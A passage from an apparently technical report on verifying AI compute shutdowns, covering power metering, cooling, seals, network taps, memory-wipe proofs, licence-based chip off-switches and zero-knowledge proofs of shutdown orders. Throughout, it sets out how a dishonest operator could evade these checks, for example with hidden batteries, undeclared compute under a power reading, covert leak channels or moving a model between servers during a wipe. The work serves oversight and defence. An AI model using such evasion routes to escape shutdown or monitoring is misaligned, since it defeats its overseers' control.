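| Video camera | Whether cables are unplugged, and who touches them | Independent observer | None if the right cables are in view |
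| Numbered seals | Whether anyone has reopened a switch or connector | Inspector | None if the seal is on the right circuit |
| Inspection | The state of the hall during the visit | Regulator or foreign inspectors | An idle server looks much like a busy one |

### Turning a reading into evidence

Whoever holds the instrument should also hold its signing key. A meter could sign a record every minute with its serial number, the circuit it measures, the reading, the time and a sequence number that shows whether any records are missing. A camera could sign the hash of each minute of video. An inspector signs a statement listing the seal numbers, the servers examined and the time. The observer can then sign a statement linking these records to the hash of the shutdown order, and enter that statement in the countersigned log.

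A signature on a reading does not show that the sensor was in the right place. If an engineer moves a meter's clamp to an unused cable, the meter will sign a reading of zero and the signature will be valid. The observer therefore has to seal the clamp in position and photograph it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that someone still has to design or find. The paper is concerned with a harder task, estimating how much computing a working data centre does, but an ordinary meter is good enough to show a large load disappear.

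### Power draw and backup supplies

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 NVIDIA H100 accelerators draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. At that rate, the 800 accelerators in the example draw 1,040 kW, and a meter on their circuit would show that load disappear at 10:04.

The reading is much harder to interpret if the cluster manager ends the jobs but leaves the servers on. If an idle server draws 2 kW, the 100 idle servers draw 200 kW, which is almost the same as 19 servers working at full power with the other 81 unplugged. If outsiders have to be convinced of a shutdown, the order should therefore require the operator to cut the power as well as stop the jobs.

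Other equipment on the same meter causes a similar problem. The four servers that the cluster manager missed in the earlier example have 32 accelerators, which draw about 42 kW. If the power drawn by offices and ordinary storage on the same circuit varies between 300 and 350 kW, those four servers could keep running without pushing the total outside its normal range. Cutting off the whole site would remove the doubt but also stop the other services, so Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI and non-AI machines in the same data centre. At an existing site, separate meters for the AI servers would be a cheaper remedy.

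The grid company is a natural choice to hold the main meter because it already has one and does not work for the operator. But many billing meters record only a total for every 15 or 30 minutes, so they could not show that a stop happened at exactly 10:04. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, notes that power monitoring depends on the utility's cooperation. If the government under suspicion owns the utility, its readings add little evidence.

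A meter at the site boundary also misses electricity that the site generates itself or draws from storage. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models everything between the accelerators and the meter as one path, including power supplies, conversion and storage. In a shutdown, storage could power accelerators without the meter registering it. A 1,000 kWh backup battery could run the four stray servers for about 24 hours while the meter read zero. A diesel generator could run them for much longer, burning perhaps 15 litres an hour, which would barely change the fuel level in a large tank.

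The observer therefore needs a list of every battery and generator, checked by walking the site, and a seal or meter on each one's output. A meter on the cables that feed the racks is better, because it measures the servers' consumption whatever the power source. An inspector still has to look for cables that bypass it.

### How much computation a power meter can miss

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a dishonest operator could fit under a given power reading. In their setting, the machines are allowed to run the work the operator declares, and a trusted meter outside the machines has to rule out any undeclared work.

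The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. It depends on the numbers being multiplied, the format in which the chip stores them, where in memory they sit, and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these, and the meter shows only the total. An operator can run the declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues turn this into an upper limit:

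hidden operations ≤ (D × (h − l) + U) / c

D is the number of declared operations, and h and l are the highest and lowest energy each might have taken. U is the uncertainty in the energy used by everything other than computing, such as fans and idle chips, and c is the lowest energy a hidden operation could take.

In measurements on NVIDIA A100 accelerators, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the declared kind of work. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. An A100 performs 8-bit operations at twice the rate of 16-bit ones, so half an hour of hidden 8-bit work can include as many operations as an hour of declared 16-bit work at full speed. A deceptive schedule hid work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 when the verifier could re-run the declared work under known conditions and the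 operator faced further restrictions.

Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power readings alone constrain computing only weakly. They do not discuss shutdowns, which are an easier case because the declared work is zero. The first part of the formula then disappears, leaving only U, the power that the observer cannot account for. If U is 50 kW on the circuit, the operator could be running about 38 accelerators at 1.3 kW each, or more in an efficient mode. If the operator has switched off everything on the circuit, U is close to zero, which leaves almost no power for hidden work.

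The observer should not reduce U by subtracting yesterday's consumption for cooling and other overheads. The operator controls the fans and idle settings, and could turn them down today and use the saved electricity for hidden work.

### Heat, cameras, seals and inspectors

Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so the cooling system provides a second measurement. Water carries away 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree that it warms up. To remove 1,040 kW with water that warms by 10 °C, the pumps have to move about 25 kilograms a second. If only the four stray servers are still running and the pumps stay at that rate, the water warms by

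42 ÷ (4.2 × 25) = 0.4 °C.

The sensors would have to be accurate to about a tenth of a degree to detect this reliably. Pipes and walls also release stored heat after a shutdown, so readings from the first few minutes are of little use.

A thermal camera inside the hall is better at finding stragglers, because four warm servers stand out among 96 that have cooled down. It is much less useful outside the building. Scher and Thiergart think that infrared satellites could detect data centres in use, partly because constant computing and cooling may hold them in a narrow temperature range all day. Satellites might therefore reveal the shutdown of a whole site, but are unlikely to reveal the shutdown of 96 servers out of 100. *How to Catch a GPU* lists noise, electromagnetic emissions and vibrations from compressors and fans as other signals that sensors near a building could pick up. Other machinery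 in the building can also produce all of these.

Cameras and seals work best when the operator has physically disconnected the servers. A camera can show an unplugged power cable and anyone who plugs it back in, but not whether a chip is computing. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own cameras, mainly to check that nobody moves or modifies chips. They also suggest proving that AI chips are off by taking them out of the servers' racks and stacking them on a table. The chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to work, so anyone who sees the table can tell that they are not running.

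A broken seal shows that someone may have reopened a switch, but it doesn't show that the servers ran. An intact seal is good evidence only to the extent that it is hard to copy, and a well-equipped state may be able to forge one. Random visits and a camera pointed at the seal make forgery riskier to attempt.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires owners to power off their chips if the treaty's technical body cannot get sufficient assurance about how the chips are being used. Inspectors on site or another approved method must then continually verify that the chips stay off. Continuous presence matters because an inspector who arrives at 13:00 cannot testify about what happened at 10:05. A meter that was already in place can cover the time before the inspector arrived, and the inspector can then check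 that nobody has tampered with it.

### Network taps and challenged records

Power and heat do not reveal what the servers were computing before they stopped. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, can help to establish this. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system for rival states that do not trust each other's chips. It would work in five steps:

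1. Taps on the links between a group of servers and the outside world hash all traffic in both directions. The verifier receives only the hashes, which serve as commitments: they fix the data without revealing it.
2. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator an identical copy of the hashes. The operator recalculates them to make sure that the tap is not leaking secrets.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic, along with a list of what each part of it was.
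4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching traffic into a closed auditing environment inside its own building.
5. At least three computers in that environment check the traffic against the hashes and repeat the computation. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. They release a verdict only if they agree.

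The operator fails the challenge if the traffic is missing or does not match its hash. If the traffic matches but the repeated computation gives a different output, the parties have to investigate whether the operator lied about the work or there was a technical fault. To avoid false alarms, the operator must record details that affect rounding, such as the software version and how many requests the accelerators processed together. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the repeated computation.

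Random challenges keep the cost down. If 1% of the records are false, 300 challenges will hit at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 challenges for the same confidence.

Cankaya published the design as a working draft to attract criticism, and lists many unsolved problems, including how to install the taps securely. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify the tap in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their device also overwrites the parts of each message where an operator could hide data, such as arbitrary numbers in packet headers, and evens out the timing of messages. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration model.

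The commitments from before 10:04 could stop the company from later changing its claim about which model was running. If the shutdown order arrives over a tapped link, the company can later produce the stored traffic, and the verifier can check that the exact bytes of the order crossed the link before the servers stopped. This would support the cluster manager's own order receipt with evidence that the manager could not have forged. If the traffic was encrypted, the company must also have kept the session keys.

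### What silence on a tapped link shows

If a tap records no traffic after 10:04, no user is receiving answers and no program inside is sending commands out over that link. For an AI system that was attacking other companies' computers, this may be the most urgent thing to know.

The servers could still be computing, since a training run can continue for days on data already inside the building. The results can be stored on a disk until the link reopens or someone carries the disk out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps on outside links do not directly prevent hidden workloads, only the removal of their results. Taps on the links between servers could reveal more, but those links carry far more data and are harder to tap. The evidence is therefore better for verifying an order to cut a system off than an order to stop a training run.

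Data can also leave by routes that bypass the cable, such as radio signals or tiny variations in power draw. Cankaya considers it far more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, about 11 megabytes could leak in a day. That is plenty for stolen passwords or instructions to an accomplice, but leaking a one-terabyte model at that rate would take more than 250 years.

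A lack of network traffic is evidence of a shutdown only if the tap recording the traffic is still working. In Cankaya's system, missing commitments are a warning that someone may have disabled the monitoring, but a genuine shutdown would produce the same gap. A tap could resolve this by sending signed heartbeats with the number of packets it has counted, even when that number is zero. It would also need its own power supply, because an emergency power cut that turned off the tap along with the servers would end the evidence just when it was needed.

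### Proofs of secure erasure

A stopped server can start again with the same model on its disks. If the order requires the company to remove the model, the verifier needs evidence of what the servers' memory contains. A proof of secure erasure provides this evidence by making each server fill its memory with other data.

Perito and Tsudik introduced the method in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), for small devices such as sensors. The verifier sends as much random data as the device can store, and the device has to reply with a hash computed from the data and a key. The last part of the data serves as the key, so the device cannot start calculating until everything has arrived. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device with 1,000 bytes of memory that hashes 1,000 random bytes correctly has no room left for its old program.

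The argument holds only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has and the device gets no help from another machine. With a hidden extra chip or a fast link to a neighbour, the device could keep the old program and store the random data elsewhere.

In the example, each of the 800 accelerators has 80 GB of memory, 64 TB in all. Sending that much random data over one link of 100 gigabits a second takes

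64 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹¹ = 5,120 seconds,

or about 85 minutes. With a link of that speed to each of the 100 servers, it would take less than a minute. Neither figure includes the servers' main memory or disks.

*Memory Wipes*, samdorey's post on work by the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a way to avoid sending so much data. The server generates the data itself from a short random seed, and each value is a hash that depends on earlier values. The verifier then asks for values at random locations and sets a deadline too short for the server to recalculate a value it has deleted.

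On the test hardware, the main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes within an assumed deadline of one millisecond. Amodo therefore arranged the data so that recovering a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes. Many of the values exist only to make the others hard to recalculate. In one configuration, filling 130 GiB of memory would have taken about 61 hours, because the server had to calculate some 2,000 values for each one it kept. Dividing the memory into sections, each with its own smaller set of values, made filling it much faster.

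Amodo first ran the basic method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and overwrote more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory and all of an attached disk. It then measured speeds on a server with NVIDIA H200 accelerators. Scaled up to one tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system, those results suggest the method would take 43 minutes, not counting disks. Disks are much slower, and a one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 MB a second averaged about 160 MB a second over a full write. At that speed, overwriting the 15 TB of disks in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours, though writing to several disks at once might shorten this.

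The test can never cover all of the server's memory, because the server needs a minimal operating system and drivers to run it. Amodo hopes to keep the uncovered memory below 1 GiB, which is too little for a large model but plenty for passwords or a program that downloads the model again.

The deadline must also be too short for a server to get help from other machines. According to Cankaya, a server can read its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from a neighbour takes one to two microseconds. He knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish the two. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a related test inside one machine, which uses hashing speed to distinguish data in an accelerator's own memory from data stored off the chip. Disconnecting the servers from one another during the test takes longer to arrange but is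 easier to check.

### Why a successful wipe does not prove that the model is gone

If the company wipes the servers one at a time, it can move the model to server 2 while it wipes server 1, then move it back. samdorey therefore requires all the memory in the system to be full at the same time. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

Even a perfect wipe of all 100 servers does not remove any copies in backups, on engineers' laptops or in other data centres. No test on the machines can detect a copy that left the building a month ago. Tap records could show whether a file the size of the model crossed the link, but only for the period when the taps were working. The wipe shows that these servers cannot resume the model until someone loads it again.

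A wipe also destroys evidence. The disks may hold the only record of what the system did before the shutdown, and H.R. 9917 would require the company to preserve the model's weights. If investigators need those weights, the company would have to deposit a sealed copy with a court or regulator before the wipe. The test also requires the servers to be on, which conflicts with an order to keep them off. It seems best to cut the power first, which clears the accelerators' memory within minutes, and to wipe the disks days later under supervision, if at all.

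### People as witnesses

Baker and colleagues include staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among their six ways of verifying an agreement. These need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a deception and how loyal they are. Secretly keeping four servers running might take only one or two engineers.

Another option is to have outsiders watch the work and sign a record of it. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, has used such witnesses since 2010 to protect the root key of DNSSEC, a system of signatures that lets computers check whether the address they receive for a website is genuine. About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony at one of two secure sites in the United States, mainly to sign the working keys for the next few months with the root key.

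The root key is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. Nobody can operate one alone:

- A ceremony administrator carries out the steps.
- An internal witness notes the time of each step and any departure from the script.
- Two safe controllers each open a different safe. One safe holds the security modules and the other holds the smartcards that activate them.
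- Crypto officers, volunteers from outside ICANN, hold the keys to the boxes in which the smartcards are stored. Each site has seven officers, and at least three have to attend.

Everyone at the ceremony follows a numbered script that ICANN has prepared. Participants compare the serial numbers on tamper-evident bags with those from the previous ceremony. Before the key is used to sign anything, someone reads the hash of the request aloud so that the others can check it against their own copies. ICANN films and streams the ceremony, outside auditors attend, and the participants sign the paperwork. The completed script goes online with the witness's notes.

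Some ceremonies also destroy key material. After ICANN replaced the first root key in 2018, staff deleted the old one from the security modules in front of witnesses. That deletion is more convincing than erasing an AI model because ICANN had created the key in a ceremony and tracked every copy since. Few companies could account for every copy of their models' weights, which engineers copy routinely.

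Much of the procedure would work in a data centre. Observers could follow a script, read out the hash of the shutdown order, compare seal numbers and check every server against the order's list, while one person notes times and exceptions. Like log witnesses, the observers should come from several organisations. A company might reasonably refuse to stream video of its server hall, but it could publish a hash of the recording and deposit the video with a court.

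ICANN's scheduling does not work for shutdowns. ICANN fixes the date of each ceremony well in advance so that the crypto officers can travel, and a delay of a few days does little harm. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe postponed a ceremony by several days, and the internet kept working on signatures made earlier. Two months later, with the pandemic restricting travel, ICANN signed nine months' worth of keys at once to reduce the need for further meetings. Shutdowns cannot be done in advance like this. If 100 servers have to stop at 10:00, there is no time to wait for three volunteers to arrive by plane.

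The scale is different too. Everyone at a root key ceremony can watch one small device on a table. In the data centre, a team needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to check all 100 servers at two minutes each, and someone could switch the first ones back on before the team reaches the last.

A company could deal with both problems by separating the shutdown from the ceremony. Staff would cut the power at 10:00 without waiting for anyone, and meters and cameras installed beforehand would record the result. On-call observers would arrive a few hours later, seal the main switches so that no server could restart, and then work through the script. Their signatures would cover the state of the hall from their arrival, and the meters and cameras would have to cover the hours before. Regular unannounced drills would show how long the observers take to arrive and whether the meters keep working when the servers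 lose power.

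## Shutdown by withholding a licence

An operator who controls a data centre's cables can stop a shutdown order from reaching the machines. For this reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a remote off-switch is reliable only if the chips must keep receiving licences, which are signed permissions to compute, in order to run. The authorisers stop the chips by refusing to renew the licences. The operator gains nothing by cutting the connection, because chips that receive no licence stop anyway.

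### Petrie's embedded off-switch

The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Every block has a simple but essential job, such as routing data or adding numbers, and decides independently of the others whether to do it:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the block does not work.
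2. The block generates a nonce, here a random 128-bit number, and sends it to the authorisers, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authorisers approve, they sign a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer wired into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
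7. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts until it receives a new licence.

The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use about 36 trillion licences in five years if each block used two a day. Even then, Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an old one at about 10⁻²⁵.

A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of them. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The four servers that the cluster manager missed in the earlier example would also stop, because every chip does its own checking.

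Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that nobody had manufactured this design or tested it against physical attacks. The same is true of the design by Petrie and colleagues, which encloses the AI chip and a supervising processor in a tamper-proof case. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, took a different kind of switch further by writing and verifying circuit designs for two experimental graphics processors. But this switch disables or slows the chip when an authenticated message arrives, so anyone who can block the message can keep the chip running.

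### Proving that no licence was issued

When authorisers withhold a licence, there is no stop order for a verifier to trace from the issuer to the enforcement point. The verifier needs evidence that nobody issued a valid licence after a certain time, and an upper limit on the allowance the chips still had. It also needs to know that the chips contain working security blocks. To check this, Petrie suggests auditing the design and taking apart a sample of the manufactured chips.

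Petrie and colleagues point out that a licence is usually enough to prove that someone issued it, but that proving nobody issued one is harder. They suggest that one state could use proof that no licence was issued to show another that a chip is not running, even if the other state cannot inspect the chip.

The authorisers could enter every licence in a countersigned log, sorted by the chips' serial numbers. Suppose accelerators 411 and 413 received licences on Tuesday and 412 did not. The log operator can prove that the entries for 411 and 413 are next to each other in the Merkle tree, so the log has no entry for 412. *Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* (2016) calls for a similar proof of absence when someone checks that a certificate has not been revoked.

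Witness attestation proves only that nobody logged a licence. Three of the five authorisers could still sign one in secret and hand it to the operator. To prevent that, the security blocks could refuse any licence that lacks countersignatures from the log witnesses. The manufacturer would also have to wire the witnesses' public keys into the chip, and the blocks would have more signatures to check.

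The verifier could also use evidence from the authorisers' keys. If a licence needs three of five signatures and three authorisers signed nothing, no valid licence can exist. Suppose each authoriser keeps their key in a hardware security module that counts its signatures and can sign the count. If three modules each show the same count at 10:00 on Wednesday as they did at 10:00 on Monday, those three keys signed nothing in between.

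If every copy of the authorisers' keys were destroyed, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. But someone could use a backup to sign a licence without changing the count in the original module, so the verifier would need to account for every copy of at least three keys.

### The latest time at which chips could run

Suppose that one licence lets an accelerator run at full speed for 24 hours, and the company renews an hour before the old allowance runs out. The last licences arrive at 09:00 on Monday, and an hour later the authorisers decide not to issue any more. At 09:00 each accelerator had

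1 hour + 24 hours = 25 hours

of allowance, so at full speed it will halt at 10:00 on Tuesday.

The chips could keep computing after that time, because Petrie's allowance counts operations, not hours. At half speed the same allowance lasts 50 hours, until 11:00 on Wednesday. At a tenth of full speed it lasts more than ten days, and a chip that sits idle with its power on could start computing again a month later. The verifier can put an upper limit of 800 × 25 = 20,000 accelerator-hours on the remaining work, but cannot say when it will end.

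To set a deadline, each block would also need a timer. Suppose it discards any allowance 24 hours after generating the nonce for that licence. The authorisers cannot sign a random nonce before it exists, so the latest running time is

time of the last licence + 24 hours.

In the example, the deadline is 09:00 on Tuesday. Holding back a licence and delivering it later would not help the operator, because the 24 hours would already be running. The verifier should add a margin for a slow timer. If the operator can slow it by 1%, the deadline becomes about 15 minutes later.

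An earlier proposal, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), gives an example of a licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about 5.8 days at 2 GHz. Idle time counts too, as long as the chip's clock is running. Halving the clock speed would double the life of the licence but would not let the chip do more work in total.

Petrie also describes a version without random numbers, in which each nonce combines the block's identifier with a counter. The authorisers could predict these nonces and sign licences months in advance. The verifier could then infer little from the last licence before 10:00 on Monday about when the chips must stop, and would have to add up every licence the operator had not yet used. A power cut would clear the allowance already in a chip, but a licence held in reserve would still work after a restart because the counter is in permanent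 memory.

Some licensing proposals do not stop the chips completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which a chip without a licence either shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. Ansari mentions a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which performance falls to 1% of normal. At that level, the 800 accelerators in the example could still do the work of eight.

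### How the quorum turns round

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could require signatures from all of a group of governments, or from a majority of them. If a renewal needs k of n signatures, the chips stop once

n − k + 1

authorisers refuse, because the remaining k − 1 are too few to renew. Any three refusals are enough under a 3-of-5 rule, and any two under a 4-of-5 rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses giving blocs of states such a veto over one another's computing. The aim would be to give states that lag behind in AI some leverage in negotiations, with little expectation that they would use the veto regularly.

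With five authorisers and a threshold of three, stopping the chips takes three people under either system. If the authorisers do nothing, for example because nobody can reach them, chips that wait for a stop order keep running, while chips that need a licence stop. An intruder who wants the chips to keep running would therefore have reason to disable the authorisers' phones only under the stop-order system. Three stolen keys would let a thief stop the chips under that system, or keep them running under the licence system.

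With licences, a higher threshold makes deliberate shutdowns easier but also causes more accidental ones. Suppose again that each authoriser is reachable with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that the company has one chance a day to renew:

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance that a renewal fails by accident | Accidental failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
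| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.009 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.081 | 30 |

Longer licences would make accidental shutdowns much rarer. If each licence lasts three days and the company still tries to renew every day, three attempts in a row have to fail before the chips stop. Under the 4-of-5 rule this would happen about once in five years instead of 30 times a year. But a deliberate refusal could then take three days to stop the chips.

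That is far too slow for the emergency at 10:00. Licences seem more useful as a backup to a stop order. The company would cut the power immediately, which in Petrie's design resets every allowance to zero, and the authorisers would withhold new licences to prevent a restart. Withholding licences would also stop stolen chips and any that the order had missed.

### Telling a refusal from an outage

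A security block halts a chip in the same way whether the authorisers refused a licence, their server crashed or someone cut a cable, so a stopped chip is no evidence that anyone decided to stop it.

A signed refusal can supply that evidence. It should list the chips' serial numbers, the last licence issued for them, the reason for refusing, and the time from which the authorisers will not renew. Enough authorisers must sign it that their refusal alone would stop the chips. Suppose that two authorisers refuse under the 3-of-5 rule while a third cannot be reached. The chips stop, but the two refusals alone would not have stopped them, so the verifier should not treat this as an authorised shutdown.

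The refusal also has to be in the countersigned log before the chips stop. Otherwise the company could have an outage and afterwards ask friendly authorisers to describe it as a refusal.

*Application of Public Ledgers* describes a revocation system in which the ledger must return either a signed revocation record or a proof that none exists, and a failure to respond raises an alarm. The licensing service could similarly answer every request with either a licence or a signed refusal. The company would report any unanswered request as a fault.

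A signed refusal does not prove that its signers kept their word, since an authoriser could sign it at 10:00 and secretly sign a licence at noon. The verifier still needs the evidence from the log and the security modules. If that licence is later found and carries separate signatures, those signatures identify who broke the refusal.

### Objections to a built-in off-switch

Whoever can refuse licences has power over everyone who depends on the chips. NVIDIA opposed building this kind of control into chips in August 2025, after China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had a backdoor, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* recounts. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* warns that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's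 parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

Petrie and colleagues want their design to be fully open source so that anyone can audit it, which answers the objection to secret controls. Requiring several governments to sign would stop any one of them from issuing licences alone. But this requirement would not stop hackers from attacking the renewal service, and if every signature were required, a single government could still shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement to be political, because many states will not accept a switch that gives others such leverage.

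Another safeguard is a baseline set of uses that never need a licence, such as small clusters of chips or particular models that authorities have declared safe. This would limit the authorisers' power but make a shutdown harder to prove, since chips without a licence might still be running. Withholding licences would also not stop a dangerous model that authorities had already declared safe. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a model's dangers may emerge long after its approval, and that bugs in the baseline rules would be hard to fix.

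An accident could also stop a service that people need. To deal with network failures, Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and having other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. This works while the chips have power. But every chip's allowance starts at zero when it powers on, so even a brief power cut would leave a hospital's chips unable to run until new licences arrived. A storm that damaged both power and communications would cause this problem. Backup batteries would help, but the hospital might also need some chips that do not require licences.

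Secure sites may have no network connection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests delivering licences through a data diode, a device that lets data in but not out. But Petrie's random nonces have to leave the site. They amount to only about 10 kB, but he accepts that even this may worry the operators of isolated data centres.

A thief who stole the authorisation keys could keep the chips running indefinitely. Petrie proposes requiring several signers, storing the keys in hardware security modules and using different keys for different batches of chips. These precautions matter more because the public key is wired into the circuit, which makes it hard for an owner to replace but also prevents the authorisers from replacing it after a theft. A threshold signature would let them change the group of signers without changing the public key, as long as the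 thief had not already obtained enough shares to sign.

### Chips already in use, and the time needed to replace them

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes licensing as a way to pause computing on hardware already in use. This approach works only if the hardware can enforce licences. Petrie's security blocks are part of the chip's circuitry, so no manufacturer can add them to the 800 accelerators in the example.

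His 2024 proposal would instead use firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. He estimated that, in the best case, an update could bring licensing to new and previously sold chips within 12 months, with a stronger hardware version to follow in two to four years. More than a year later, NVIDIA still said that its chips had no kill switches. Firmware is easier to attack, because a thief may have to defeat only one mechanism. Operators could also refuse to install the update, a problem *Technical Options* raises for voluntary updates in general.

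Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Built-in off-switches and hardware-enforced licences were rated "requires R&D", the third point on the scale, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Multiparty control, in which several parties must sign before a large training run can begin, was rated "speculative". Ansari lists several unanswered questions about it, including who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys and what happens when one does not respond. The last question is especially difficult for shutdowns, because a missing signature has the same effect as a refusal.

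Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough for a block protected against physical attacks. Part of that concern is about attackers who extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or emissions, which does not apply to Petrie's main design because its blocks store only a public key. But circuits that detect deliberate electrical faults would take up extra space. The blocks could grow somewhat, since at five times the size they would still use only about 2.5% of an H100's transistors.

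Time is a bigger obstacle than space. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Ansari expects the most important mechanisms to take six to eight years or more. The ratings are Ansari's own judgements from published work, so confidential projects may be further ahead.

Current policy focuses more on where chips are. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that some overseas AI data centres would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify their chips' location and identity, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. The proposed Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and notify the U.S. government if they suspect prohibited users have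 obtained them, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports. Tracking could help a verifier establish which chips a shutdown should have covered, but it would not stop them from running.

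## Zero-knowledge proofs about a shutdown

A company may have all the evidence a verifier needs but have good reasons not to share it. The signatures on a shutdown order identify people who may face retaliation, and power readings can show competitors how heavily the company was using its servers. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company show that a statement about this evidence is true without revealing the evidence.

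The prover holds a private input, such as three signatures. The verifier sees only the proof and the public inputs, such as the hash of the order. Cryptographers call the private input a "witness", but this meaning is unrelated to log witnesses or independent observers, so "private input" is less confusing.

A succinct proof is short and quick to check even if the statement would take a lot of computing to check directly, but it does not necessarily hide anything. *Prezta* (Wei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) uses a "zero-knowledge virtual machine", software that proves a program ran correctly, but relies only on the proofs being short and hard to forge. *Benchmarks Report* (2026) compares 15 proof systems, seven of which do not hide the private input, so a company that wants to protect its authorisers has to avoid those seven.

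### A statement about three signatures

For the 10:00 shutdown, the company might prove this statement:

> We know three valid signatures on the order with hash H, each made with a different key in the registry with root R and dated between 09:58 and 10:03.

R is the root of a Merkle tree that contains the authorisers' public keys. Each authoriser signs H together with the time.

| Public inputs | Private inputs |
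|---|---|
| R, the root of the registry | The three public keys |
| H, the hash of the order | Their positions in the registry |
| The start and end of the time window | The hashes that connect each key to R |
| The number of signatures required | The three signatures and their times |

The proof has to cover four checks:

1. Each signature is valid for H and its time.
2. Each key belongs to the tree with root R.
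3. The three positions in the registry are different.
4. Each time falls within the window.

The verifier must get R and H from a source it trusts, such as the countersigned log. Otherwise the company could create a registry of its own keys, sign with three of them and produce a valid proof. Wei and colleagues warn of the same problem and require the receiving device to authenticate every public input itself, for example by taking the time from its own clock.

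A proof can also be copied and sent again. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) leaves replay checks to the receiving system, because a proof cannot record what that system has already accepted. The cluster manager would still need its list of used shutdown order identifiers.

### From a policy to a proof

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an AI agent attach a proof to an action before carrying it out, to show that the action complies with an agreed policy. A shutdown order could carry such a certificate too. The method has four steps:

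1. The policy's author writes it as a logical formula.
2. A compiler, a program that translates code, turns the formula into equations.
3. The prover uses the private input to make a proof that the equations have a solution.
4. The receiving system checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails.

Gabbay represents "true" by zero and "false" by any positive number. The statement "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose that the authorisers may only stop servers, and only in hall 2 or hall 3. If a is the code for the action, with 1 meaning "stop", and h is the hall, the policy becomes

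(a − 1)² + (h − 2)² × (h − 3)² = 0.

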